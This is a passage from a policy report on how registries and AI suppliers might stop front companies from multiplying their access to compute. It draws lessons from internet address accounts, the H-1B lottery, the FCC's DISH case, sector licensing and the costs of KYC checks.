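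By late 2019 there were more than 5,500 extra accounts, over 20 percent of the total. If each had collected one set, they would have held about 5.6 million addresses, more than seven times as many as Micfo obtained by fraud. A fairly small number of members opened dozens of accounts at once, and many closed them soon after the 24 months ended.

The RIPE NCC could count these accounts without searching for them, because each was attached to a known member. This was the main advantage of allowing them, but the financial incentive remained until November 2019, when the supply ran out. Since then, only accounts that have never received IPv4 addresses can get any, and each receives 256 instead of 1,024. Demand fell, rose again in 2021 as address prices went up, and declined from late 2023 as prices fell. On 1 August 2026, 410 members held 708 extra accounts. Schmidt attributes most of the decline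 to lower prices and higher account costs.

Schmidt now favours reconsidering the extra accounts. He argues that tax, transparency and KYC rules have made it harder to create a separate company, and that the RIPE NCC knows more about who controls its members than it did in 2016. He also notes that relatively few members seem to have used separate companies after the vote, though they had little reason to when an extra account was easier to open. The ban lasted only about six months, and neither article gives the number of entities created during it. AI suppliers could still face a similar problem. A cloud provider can add up a customer's use across several accounts under one name, but if it forbids extra accounts without changing the allowance, some customers may return under names that it cannot connect.

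Like internet addresses, chips can be kept until a resale restriction ends and then sold. Rented compute can't be saved this way, because an unused hour on a chip is lost. A provider can also reduce a customer's allowance from one month to the next, which the RIPE NCC could not do with addresses it had already handed out.

The extra accounts also brought in fees, and the RIPE NCC usually returned any surplus to its members as a discount the following year. A cloud provider likewise earns money from a nominal customer that pays its bills, so it has a reason not to investigate that customer closely.

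### The H-1B visa lottery

US employers use H-1B visas to hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Since the 2021 fiscal year, an employer has had to register each worker it wants to hire, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) selects from the registrations by lottery. An employer can apply for the visa only if its registration is selected.

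Through the 2024 fiscal year, USCIS ran the H-1B visa lottery by drawing from registrations, so a worker with several registrations had several chances. An employer could register a worker only once, but any number of employers could register the same worker. USCIS selected about a quarter of eligible registrations for 2024. If each had an equal and independent chance, a worker with three registrations would have had a better than even chance of selection, and a worker with five would have had about three chances in four.

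Some of these workers had several genuine job offers. Others had employers that cooperated to improve the odds, although each employer had to declare under penalty of perjury that it had not done so. USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) does not separate the two groups, or say how many of the employers were nominal entities. It does publish how many registrations were for workers who had more than one:

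| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For workers with several registrations | Share | USCIS drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% | Registrations |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% | Registrations |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% | Registrations |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% | Registrations |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% | Workers |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% | Workers |

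The Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, changed the lottery with its rule *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024). Each worker now enters once, however many employers register them, so extra registrations no longer improve the worker's chances. If USCIS selects the worker, every employer that registered them may apply. Employers must give the number of the worker's passport or equivalent travel document, and a worker with two passports may use only one.

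In the first year of the new system, registrations fell by 88 percent among workers with several registrations and rose by about a fifth, from 350,103 to 423,028, among workers with only one. Both changes would be expected if some workers who had previously needed several registrations now used only one.

The registration fee rose from $10 in fiscal year 2025 to $215 in fiscal year 2026. The increase therefore cannot explain the first, much larger fall, but it may have contributed to the second. It could also help explain why the number of workers with only one registration fell by about a fifth in 2026. The number of employers rose that year from about 52,700 to about 57,600, so the higher fee did not visibly reduce overall employer participation in the lottery.

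USCIS also credits its fraud investigations. It used evidence from the 2023 and 2024 lotteries to deny and revoke petitions and to refer cases for criminal prosecution. The investigations and the new system overlapped, so it is impossible to tell from the counts how much each contributed. The new system probably mattered more, because it removed the gain even for employers that did not expect to be caught.

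Registrations fell again to 211,600 for the 2027 fiscal year, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. The drop is weak evidence of fewer duplicate registrations because other changes could also explain it. Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) reports that the lottery now gives better odds to workers in more senior and better-paid jobs, and that some workers hired from abroad are subject to a $100,000 fee. An employer that wants to cheat now has more reason to exaggerate a worker's pay than to arrange a second registration.

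The department had also planned to forbid related companies from registering the same worker. It postponed that rule, noting that such registrations should no longer increase anyone's chances. Because USCIS counted workers, it did not have to find out which companies were related.

AI suppliers have no unit as convenient to count as the H-1B worker, who is the person the visa is for and so can't be replaced by someone else. An organisation that applies for access to a hosted model can send a different employee to show a passport each time, and a government that backs an applicant could supply many people with genuine passports. Each H-1B worker also needs only one visa, whereas developers need very different amounts of compute, so giving each person or company the same number of chips would leave many with too few and others with more than they need.

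### DISH and the small-business discount

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies in the United States. To help small companies compete with large carriers, it has offered them bidding credits, which reduce the price of a licence. In the AWS-3 auction, which ended in January 2015, a company with average yearly revenue of no more than $15 million could get a 25 percent discount.

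The FCC counted the revenue of anyone who controlled a bidder, but not that of a large investor without control. DISH Network, a satellite television company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, held an indirect 85 percent stake in each of two bidders, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless. Together the two bidders won licences for about $13.3 billion and claimed about $3.3 billion in credits, almost $2 billion for Northstar and about $1.4 billion for SNR.

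The bidders had disclosed DISH's stakes in them, and the dispute was over whether DISH also controlled them. After the auction, the winners had to submit their agreements, and other parties could ask the FCC to deny the applications. The FCC examined who would make policy and run the business, who would pay for it and who would receive the profits. In August 2015 it concluded that DISH had control in practice. DISH had lent the companies most of the money and was to manage the building and operation of their networks. The owners also had strong financial reasons to sell their remaining shares to DISH after a few years. With DISH's revenue added to their own, neither company qualified as small.

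Northstar and SNR lost the credits. They gave up licences for which they had bid about $3.4 billion and paid the full price for the rest. They also challenged the decision, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's finding that DISH controlled them but held that the FCC should have given them a chance to renegotiate their agreements with DISH. The FCC reviewed the revised agreements and in 2020 again found that DISH controlled the companies. The court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

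In 2015, the FCC also prohibited most agreements between bidders to coordinate their bids and limited the total credit a small business could receive. The limit was $25 million in several later auctions, so a large company would have needed more than 130 nominal bidders to collect $3.3 billion. The limit makes each nominal bidder less valuable but, like any per-entity allowance, still leaves some reason to register more of them.

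This case most resembles the problem of control in AI access. In the earlier example, the FCC's questions might expose a Chinese developer that owned no shares in the Singapore company but lent it money and received its trained model. However, a 50 percent ownership test would have caught DISH without those questions. The FCC had chosen not to use one so that small companies could raise money from large investors.

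The FCC was in a stronger position than most AI registries. It had the companies' agreements because they needed its approval. A front company and a state-backed principal might put nothing in writing, or give the registry a false contract. Spectrum licences also run for years, so the FCC could demand payment while the companies still wanted to use them. A customer that needs 1,000 chips for a month could finish training before a dispute about who controlled it was settled.

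### What each remedy achieved

| Case | Gain from one more entity | Extra or duplicate applicants | Main remedies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | Another limited connection to the registry | Over 1,500 registrars under one brand in 2026 | Yearly fees | DropCatch has kept growing |
| ARIN | About 76,000 addresses on average | 10 invented companies | Revocation, arbitration, prosecution | Most unsold addresses returned; five-year sentence |
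| RIPE NCC | 1,024 addresses, later 256 | Over 5,500 accounts in late 2019 | Waiting period, short ban, smaller sets | 708 accounts in 2026, mostly because of prices and costs |
| H-1B lottery | Another chance of selection | 408,891 registrations for workers with several (2024) | Drawing workers instead of registrations | 47,314 a year later |
| AWS-3 auction | 25 percent off winning bids | 2 bidders | Control test | About $3.3 billion in credits refused |

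Changing the unit of allocation had the clearest measured effect. It worked for H-1B visas because the new unit, a worker with a passport, is hard to duplicate and easy to recognise. The obvious unit for compute is the corporate group, but a registry that counts groups has to find out who owns each company, so it again faces the problem of establishing who controls them. The registry could instead divide compute in proportion to verified need, so that a developer would gain nothing by splitting into several companies, as the earlier calculation showed. Reviewers would then have to notice when two companies submit the same project, much as USCIS can notice the same passport number. No choice of unit would stop a barred developer from getting compute through a single front company.

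A control test can catch such a front, but each case takes a lot of work. The FCC and the courts spent about eight years on two companies. An AI registry could justify that much work only for very large orders, and would have to finish the test before granting access.

Fees deter only applicants whose gain is smaller than the fee. On the 2017 figures, DropCatch's accreditation fees would have had to rise about twelvefold, to roughly $47,000 a year per registrar, to equal its revenue from .com names sold without an auction. The last few hundred registrars were presumably worth less than the average, so a smaller increase might have stopped DropCatch from adding more. In the H-1B lottery, a higher fee alone would probably not have ended duplicate registrations, because even $215 is little for an employer to pay for a better chance of hiring a particular worker. At the RIPE NCC, the number of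 extra accounts rose and fell with the price of addresses, which suggests that members were weighing costs against profits. A developer backed by a government may not do so, because a government that wants the model for military or strategic reasons may pay far more for a front company than the compute would fetch on the market.

Prosecutors could punish Golestan because he lived in South Carolina and had assets there, and the court could order him to forfeit some of the address rights. His sentence may have deterred others, but nobody has measured whether invented companies became less common at ARIN afterwards. A principal abroad with its government's support would be much harder to punish.

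## What do licences in other sectors require beyond registration?

The fees and counting rules in those markets changed how much an extra entity could gain. A licensing authority can also require more of an entity before it gains anything. It checks whether the applicant has the money, premises and people to do the work safely, and it usually keeps the power to inspect the holder and withdraw the licence. A company with only a certificate of incorporation and a director's passport should fail any of the tests below. Licensed companies have still had front companies as customers, and some have been fronts themselves.

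### Banks and payment firms

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, decides who may open a national bank. The founders must raise enough capital and present a business plan, and the proposed directors and senior managers must undergo background checks. Federal examiners then visit at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and sound. Regulators can fine directors and managers personally or ban them from banking. Those affected can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

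TD Bank was subject to all these requirements when it pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department said the bank had failed to automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, for more than six years. Three criminal networks moved over $670 million through its accounts, and one of them used at least five shell companies.

British payment firms are a closer comparison for young AI companies, since many are small and new. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may refuse an applicant only if the applicant fails a listed condition. The applicant must have its head office in the United Kingdom and hold its initial capital before approval. The required capital is at most €125,000 for a payment firm and €350,000 for an e-money institution, which also stores customers' money electronically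 under similar rules. Significant owners must be "fit and proper persons", and managers need a good reputation and relevant experience. The applicant must also submit a business plan with a three-year budget forecast.

The FCA has three months to decide on a complete application. If it intends to refuse, it must send the applicant a warning notice and consider any reply. The applicant can take a final refusal to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. The authorisation rules set no inspection interval.

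In one set of FCA figures, 74 percent of applications for a full e-money licence failed, compared with 29 percent across all the sectors listed. Formal refusals are rare, however. For 2023/24, the FCA recorded 172 withdrawals by payment and e-money firms, 10 rejections and no refusals. When a weak applicant withdraws, there is usually no published decision for another registry to find.

Passing the test has not always been good evidence that a firm is sound. *Together in Electric Schemes* (Cowdock and Garrod, 2021), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, examined 261 e-money firms that the FCA had authorised. It found warning signs of money laundering at 100 of them, in the firms' activities or the past of their owners and directors. These signs are not proof, and several people named in the report denied wrongdoing. One firm, Allied Wallet, obtained new authorisations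 from the FCA four times after an FBI investigation into illegal gambling payments had named its owner and its US branch. It later settled US charges of knowingly processing fraudulent transactions.

Cowdock and Garrod also noted that e-money managers were outside the regime that makes senior managers at British banks personally accountable. The British government has since raised its money-laundering risk rating for financial technology firms from medium to high, according to NAVEX's *Analyzing the UK's New National Risk Assessment*. The government also warned in its assessment that some firms outsource their compliance work, which can weaken their controls, according to Financial Institutions News' *National risk assessment shows increased risk arising from adoption of financial technologies* (2025).

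### Distributors of controlled drugs

A company that distributes opioids or other controlled drugs in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Although this is called registration, the DEA first judges whether approval would serve the public interest, considering the applicant's safeguards against diversion, its compliance with state law and any drug convictions. The distributor needs a separate registration for each warehouse and must renew it every year. Investigators check the site's security before approval and return every few years.

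Distributors must also run a system for spotting suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. The rules define these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from the normal pattern. If the DEA wants to revoke a registration, the company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The head of the agency then decides, and a federal appeals court can review the decision. When the DEA sees an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration at once.

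McKesson was a real business, one of the largest US drug distributors. In 2008 it paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had not reported suspicious orders. According to the Justice Department, it then processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, or about one in 100,000. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million and to suspend its registrations at distribution centres in four states.

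A House committee found a similar failure in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 2,900 people. Distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies there between 2006 and 2016, or about 650 per resident per year, although many customers probably came from elsewhere. Executives have seldom gone to prison over such orders, but in 2023 a court sentenced the former head of Rochester Drug Cooperative, a distributor in New York State, to 27 months.

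The November 2026 chip rule likewise relies on suppliers and data centres to examine customers who pay them. The orders McKesson received came from pharmacies with their own registrations, so it learned very little by confirming that a customer was licensed. The size of the orders was the useful evidence, and McKesson already had that information.

### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program covers US laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture decide on applications. A laboratory needs secure rooms, written plans for safety and security, and a named "responsible official" who answers for compliance. The FBI checks that official and everyone who will have access to the pathogens. It also checks anyone who owns half or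 more of a private company that applies.

A laboratory's registration lasts at most three years. Inspectors visit before approval and before renewal, and can come unannounced in between. A laboratory can appeal against refusal or revocation within 30 days, but only in writing to the department that runs the programme. Anyone who knowingly passes a listed pathogen to an unregistered recipient faces up to five years in prison.

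An empty office could hardly pass these checks. The best-known failures have happened in genuine laboratories with vetted staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that a Defense Department laboratory had sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The laboratory's staff thought they had killed the bacteria, and background checks could not have revealed that their method didn't work.

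Licensing officials also examine only those who apply. In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with containers labelled as various pathogens. The CDC reported no listed agents there, but a House committee criticised the agency for not testing the samples. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that buys smuggled chips and never applies to register.

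### Approved end users in export control

An export-control agency can approve a foreign buyer in advance, so that suppliers don't need a licence for every shipment. BIS created its Validated End-User programme for this purpose in 2007 and opened it to data centres in 2024. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, among others, consider the applicant's ownership, record, business relationships and security. They must approve the applicant unanimously, but a majority can remove it later.

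The approval covers named sites and products, so another subsidiary cannot use it for a nearby building. The buyer must keep records and agree to visits by US officials, though the rules set no fixed interval between visits. A manager who wilfully breaks the conditions can face criminal penalties under US export law, if the US can bring that person before its courts. The programme has no independent tribunal for refused applicants, but their suppliers can still apply for individual licences.

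GAO warned in 2008 that the Commerce Department had no agreement with the Chinese government on visits to approved companies in China, so a company's consent might not be enough to allow a visit. The chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies approved there. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its dealings with China's military-industrial complex. The US government had reversed its view of a company that had passed a far more thorough review than most AI customers face, though the listing does not establish that SMIC misused anything it received as an approved buyer.

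### The AI tiers beside the licences

| Gate | Who decides | What must exist first | Inspection | Personal liability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national bank | OCC | Capital, vetted directors and managers | At least every 12 or 18 months | Fines, bans, prosecution | Hearing, then federal court |
| UK payment firm | FCA | Capital, UK head office, fit owners and managers | No fixed interval | E-money managers outside the bank regime in 2021 | Upper Tribunal |
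| US drug distributor | DEA | Secure site, order monitoring | Before approval, then every few years | Prosecution, rarely of executives | Hearing, then federal court |
| US pathogen laboratory | CDC or Agriculture Department | Secure laboratory, FBI-checked staff | Before approval and renewal | Up to five years for an unlawful transfer | In writing to the department |
| Approved end user | Committee of US departments | Named site, satisfactory record and security | Visits, no fixed interval | Export penalties, hard to enforce abroad | No independent tribunal |
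| Rented compute, section 744.24 | Data centre and supplier; BIS above the limit | Customer and ownership records | No fixed interval | Export penalties | To BIS, after a licence refusal |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cyber tiers | The developer | Verified identity; for some tiers, an organisation | No routine visits announced | Only under general law | To the developer |

The AI tiers have much lighter entry requirements. None requires capital, a secure site or a named person who answers for the organisation's conduct. AI companies have one advantage over the DEA or the FCA, because they can monitor how their own models are used and stop that use within minutes. But unlike a British payment firm, a customer who loses access by mistake cannot appeal to a public tribunal.

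### Buying, renting and borrowing a licence

Licensing makes nominal entities more expensive. Someone who wanted 20 e-money firms would need €7 million in capital, or €350,000 per firm, as well as 20 credible management teams. The owner keeps the capital, so the cost of tying it up is the lost interest, which at 5 percent is €17,500 a year per firm. Finding managers who can pass the checks is probably harder, and would stop most people who only want an extra free allowance.

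An existing licence is worth more when new ones are hard to get. Cowdock and Garrod found licensed British e-money firms for sale on LinkedIn and corporate-service websites for between £600,000 and £1.5 million, though these prices may also cover the firm's capital and some customers. According to City AM's *FCA licence approvals slump*, the FCA granted no full e-money licences in the last quarter of 2024 and only six in the following half-year, about one in six of the applications it closed.

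An example with invented amounts shows how the approval rate affects the price of a licensed firm. Suppose a licence is worth £2 million to a buyer, and an application costs £100,000. If the FCA grants 71 percent of applications, applying is worth £1.32 million on average, so the buyer would pay up to £680,000 more to buy a licensed firm instead. If it grants one in six, applying is worth about £230,000, and the buyer would pay up to £1.77 million. In this example, stricter entry checks more than double the price, provided that the regulator accepts the buyer as the firm's new owner.

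Such sales can be lawful. Anyone who wants 10 percent or more of a British payment or e-money firm needs the FCA's approval first, so the buyer faces a fitness test too. But the buyer can put forward someone with a clean record. For this reason, Cowdock and Garrod wanted the FCA to look at owners' close relatives and business associates, which it no longer appeared to do. They also described professionals who specialise in obtaining licences for clients. An applicant can hire one to write a convincing business plan.

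Renting a licence is often easier than buying the company that holds it. Two brothers in Florida, neither a doctor, ran pain clinics by employing doctors who had DEA registrations. Prosecutors said the clinics distributed about 20 million oxycodone pills between 2008 and early 2010. The registrations were genuine and stayed in the doctors' names, while the brothers controlled the business. An AI company could face the same arrangement if a security firm it had vetted for its cyber tier sent requests on behalf of a paying outsider. Checking the firm again would not help much, because its ownership and staff would be the same.

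Some licensing rules limit the trade in licences. A DEA registrant cannot transfer its registration without the agency's written consent, and a distributor cannot use one warehouse's registration at another. Under the British payment regulations, the FCA can cancel a licence if the firm provides no payment services in its first 12 months or stops business for more than six months. This makes it harder to keep unused licences for sale, though a few genuine customers may be enough to avoid cancellation. A registry for AI access could tie approval to named people and sites and cancel it after long inactivity.

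Licensing, like a payroll check, mainly deters applicants who need many cheap entities. A licensed company costing £1.5 million would have added little more than 1 percent to the cost of Hao Global's $160.8 million order.

### A licence for AI developers

Some proposals would license the companies that build AI models as well as check their customers. On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released an outline for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company in the United States to hold a federal charter. Her office says the Act would combine features of national bank charters with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026)).

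Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve the rest. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which is a clearer personal duty than any of the AI tiers impose.

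The main argument for licensing is that some harm can't be put right afterwards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds assume somebody can pay for the damage. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, nobody could, so the authorities would have to act before the model was in use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on US regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where companies need approval before they may build or sell. It proposes that developers present a safety case before development begins, and argues that such a system would be constitutional because its procedures protect companies from arbitrary refusal.

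A developer licence could also help with nominal entities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. A cloud provider could then ask for a licence before renting out enough chips for such a run. A new company with no staff would have trouble getting a licence, though it could still train smaller models.

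Critics object that licensing would protect the companies that already dominate the market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which favours regulation, warns that only large laboratories might be able to afford heavy compliance costs. A licence costing $10 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer earning $5 billion and 20 percent from one earning $50 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that an industry can dominate its regulator. It cites the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The risk is greater in AI because a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more than the officials who supervise them.

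Banking offers some evidence on how much licensing keeps newcomers out. More than 100 new banks a year opened in the United States between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013, after the financial crisis had led to stricter rules. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), by the US Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich, estimates that at least 75 to 80 percent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because of the weak economy and low interest rates. Banks already needed licences before the rules tightened, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of introducing licences where none existed.

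Supporters can limit the burden by exempting smaller developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would set a computing threshold high enough to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests requirements that increase with a model's capability, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. Jayapal would go further by barring companies from owning both AI models and AI infrastructure, which would break up some of the largest incumbents. But a start-up that reached $1 billion would have to win a vote in Congress, where established companies have more lobbyists.

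Exemptions also bring back the incentive to split. Under the charter outline, a group could form three companies worth $400 million each and avoid the vote in Congress, unless the law counted them together. The outline does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Anthropic's draft bill, which would impose safety duties without a licence, has a similar weakness. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A developer just above those amounts could try to move revenue or research into an affiliate.

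Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of very severe harm. This would protect developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary decisions. The bipartisan Frontier Act would instead license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Licensing the assessors would cost small developers less, but it would give developers another reason to borrow a licence, because they could gain from a friendly assessor that looked independent.

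None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026, and Jayapal had not turned her outline into a bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump, who has dismissed calls for strong AI regulation, remains in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

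## What do strict checks cost genuine applicants, and can a gate be designed to need fewer?

Capital requirements and site inspections can stop genuine applicants as well as nominal ones, and so can much lighter checks. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply to use a hosted model, and 200 of them are nominal entities. The registry's check catches 90 percent of the nominal applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 670 applicants, of whom 180 are nominal and 490, or nearly three in four, are genuine. It misses the other 20 nominal applicants.

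When nominal applicants are rarer, a larger share of the flags is wrong, because the number of genuine applicants flagged hardly changes:

| Nominal entities among 10,000 applicants | Caught | Missed | Genuine applicants flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |

AI companies and cloud providers do not publish how many of their applicants turn out to be nominal, so outsiders cannot tell which row is most realistic.

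With 200 nominal applicants, a registry that refuses everyone it flags turns away 2.7 genuine applicants for each nominal one. This policy makes sense only if admitting a nominal entity does at least 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. With 20 nominal applicants, the ratio rises to almost 28. The policy might be justified for an order of 1,000 H100s, but it would not be for a free trial.

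The registry can instead review flagged files more closely. At two hours each, the 670 files would take one reviewer about eight months. If the reviewer clears 90 percent of the genuine applicants and confirms 90 percent of the nominal ones, the registry refuses 49 genuine applicants instead of 490. The other 441 get access late, and the number of nominal entities admitted rises from 20 to 38.

### Who bears the cost

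The 5 percent error rate is an average, and some applicants face a much higher one. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 genuine applicants are new companies, and the check wrongly flags 30 percent of them because they have no accounts, payroll history or previous customers. Those 300 companies account for most of the 490 mistakes, and the error rate for the other 8,800 applicants is about 2 percent. Delay also tends to hurt new companies more, because an established developer can keep working under its existing contracts, while a new company may have no other source of compute.

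Independent researchers have trouble with any gate that requires applicants to belong to an organisation. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby. Using a model he accessed through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Justicz took two hours to find a severe vulnerability that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The maintainers have since fixed it. A tier reserved for security companies would have excluded him. But Justicz said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, which someone with malicious intentions could also do easily.

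Applicants from countries with poor company registers may be unable to prove who owns them. Under the November 2026 chip rule, a data centre raises the same red flag for its supplier whether it refuses to say who owns its customers or cannot document this because no public record exists. The rule on affiliates of listed companies would make the problem more widespread if BIS reinstated it. Tewarie (2025), in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*, considers compliance impossible without tracing a foreign buyer's ownership up to its ultimate beneficial owners.

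According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing "Affiliate" Rule* (2025), BIS acknowledged that checking a customer's ownership can take more time and money than checking names against a list, especially where ownership is opaque. The government's combined screening list would not show the unlisted affiliates, so suppliers would have to do their own research or pay for it. If an ownership report costs $2,000 and a supplier expects to earn $500 from the order, the supplier will probably turn the customer away without finding out whether the customer is honest.

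Checks aimed at foreigners also affect domestic customers. When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, objected that providers would have to verify everybody because they could not otherwise tell who was foreign (CCIA 2024). A driver's licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one too. An American without a passport might therefore find it harder to open a cloud account than many other kinds of account.

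Some people can prove who they are but don't want to. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, the Free Press Journal reports. The check usually takes less than five minutes, but many users called it an invasion of privacy. Some announced online that they were cancelling their subscriptions or moving to a competitor, though such announcements are poor evidence of how many left.

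### Privacy

The most detailed privacy objection comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. In its comments on the Commerce proposal, CDT (2024) expected many providers to keep copies of identity documents to show auditors they had checked them. Journalists, dissidents and frequent business travelers could be harmed if somebody stole or misused the copies. Foreign customers would be at greater risk because the proposal's two-year retention period applied to their records. CDT warned that storing these records would make providers attractive targets for some of the attackers the rule was meant to stop.

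The Global Network Initiative, an alliance concerned with free expression and privacy, added that governments would order providers to hand over the data. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the alliance feared harm to civil society groups and marginalised people around the world.

Both organisations also objected on legal grounds to the separate duty to report foreign customers who train large models. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the US government to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant before getting customer records from a provider. CDT argued that a regulation could not override that statute, but it did not think the identity checks themselves broke the act. A registry that does not share its records could therefore avoid this objection, but not the concern about theft.

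CDT supported the aim of the proposal and suggested that providers destroy identity documents promptly after checking them, and keep less information about foreign customers for a shorter time. Deletion would make it harder for a registry to detect the same passport behind several companies. The registry could keep only a coded version of the passport number, produced with a secret key, which would reveal a repeat without storing the document. Anthropic has a verification company, Persona, hold the images instead of storing them on its own servers, but a company that stores documents for many clients may be a tempting target.

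Neither side has much direct evidence. The Commerce proposal never took effect, so nobody could measure how many customers it exposed or how many attackers it stopped. CDT bases its warning on the incentives of providers and thieves, and cites no case in which a cloud provider's identity records harmed a customer. Supporters rely mostly on the fraud that suppliers found without such a rule.

### Does more information catch more offenders?

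The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a broader case against KYC rules for AI in November 2026. It imagines a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang member entering the same prompt to map a network. The AI company cannot tell from the prompts which user is honest, and if it asks, the criminal will lie. Cato concludes that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

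The example also supports identity checks, because it shows why an AI company cannot rely on the content of requests alone. The company can ask the hospital whether it hired the tester. The criminal would then need a false referee or a stolen account, which is harder to get than a false statement. A well-prepared front company could still pass, so the argument has some force against checks that use independent evidence, though less than against a KYC form that nobody verifies.

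Cato's evidence comes mainly from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making smaller deposits. Congress then made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports. Cato thinks AI users could avoid a limit even more easily by spreading work across accounts, providers and models on their own hardware. It also reports that in one year the bank-reporting system cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the US tax authority, or roughly one for every 100,000 reports.

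The ratio understates the value of the reports because it leaves out investigations by other agencies and crimes that people didn't attempt for fear of being reported. But the experiments in which banks treated suspicious and harmless shell companies alike suggest that collecting more information doesn't necessarily make institutions better at judging risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses that would have to pay for the checks, called KYC ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale. Individual checks can still work, as the failed order for 750 servers in a Thai company's name showed.

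Vague rules would make the burden worse. "Cyber-related activity" could include routine software updates as well as attacks, and an AI company that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would have reason to flag every doubtful case. The company's records could also reveal which companies had unfixed security weaknesses, so anyone who stole them would have a list of targets. Cato expects researchers and journalists to stop asking sensitive questions if they know the government might review them. These predictions are plausible, but Cato does not measure how much research would be lost.

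Cato would rather try harsher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security first. US authorities have little power over offenders abroad, which weakens penalties just as, by Cato's own account, it weakens KYC enforcement. Better security does not depend on catching anyone, but it takes time to put in place. Cato accepts KYC where an AI company gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems, so it and supporters of KYC disagree largely about how many models and customers the checks should cover.

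### Do limits favour attackers?

Fernholz reports that security professionals feel at a disadvantage when they cannot use the best models, while attackers can avoid the gate by downloading open-weight models and removing the safeguards. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

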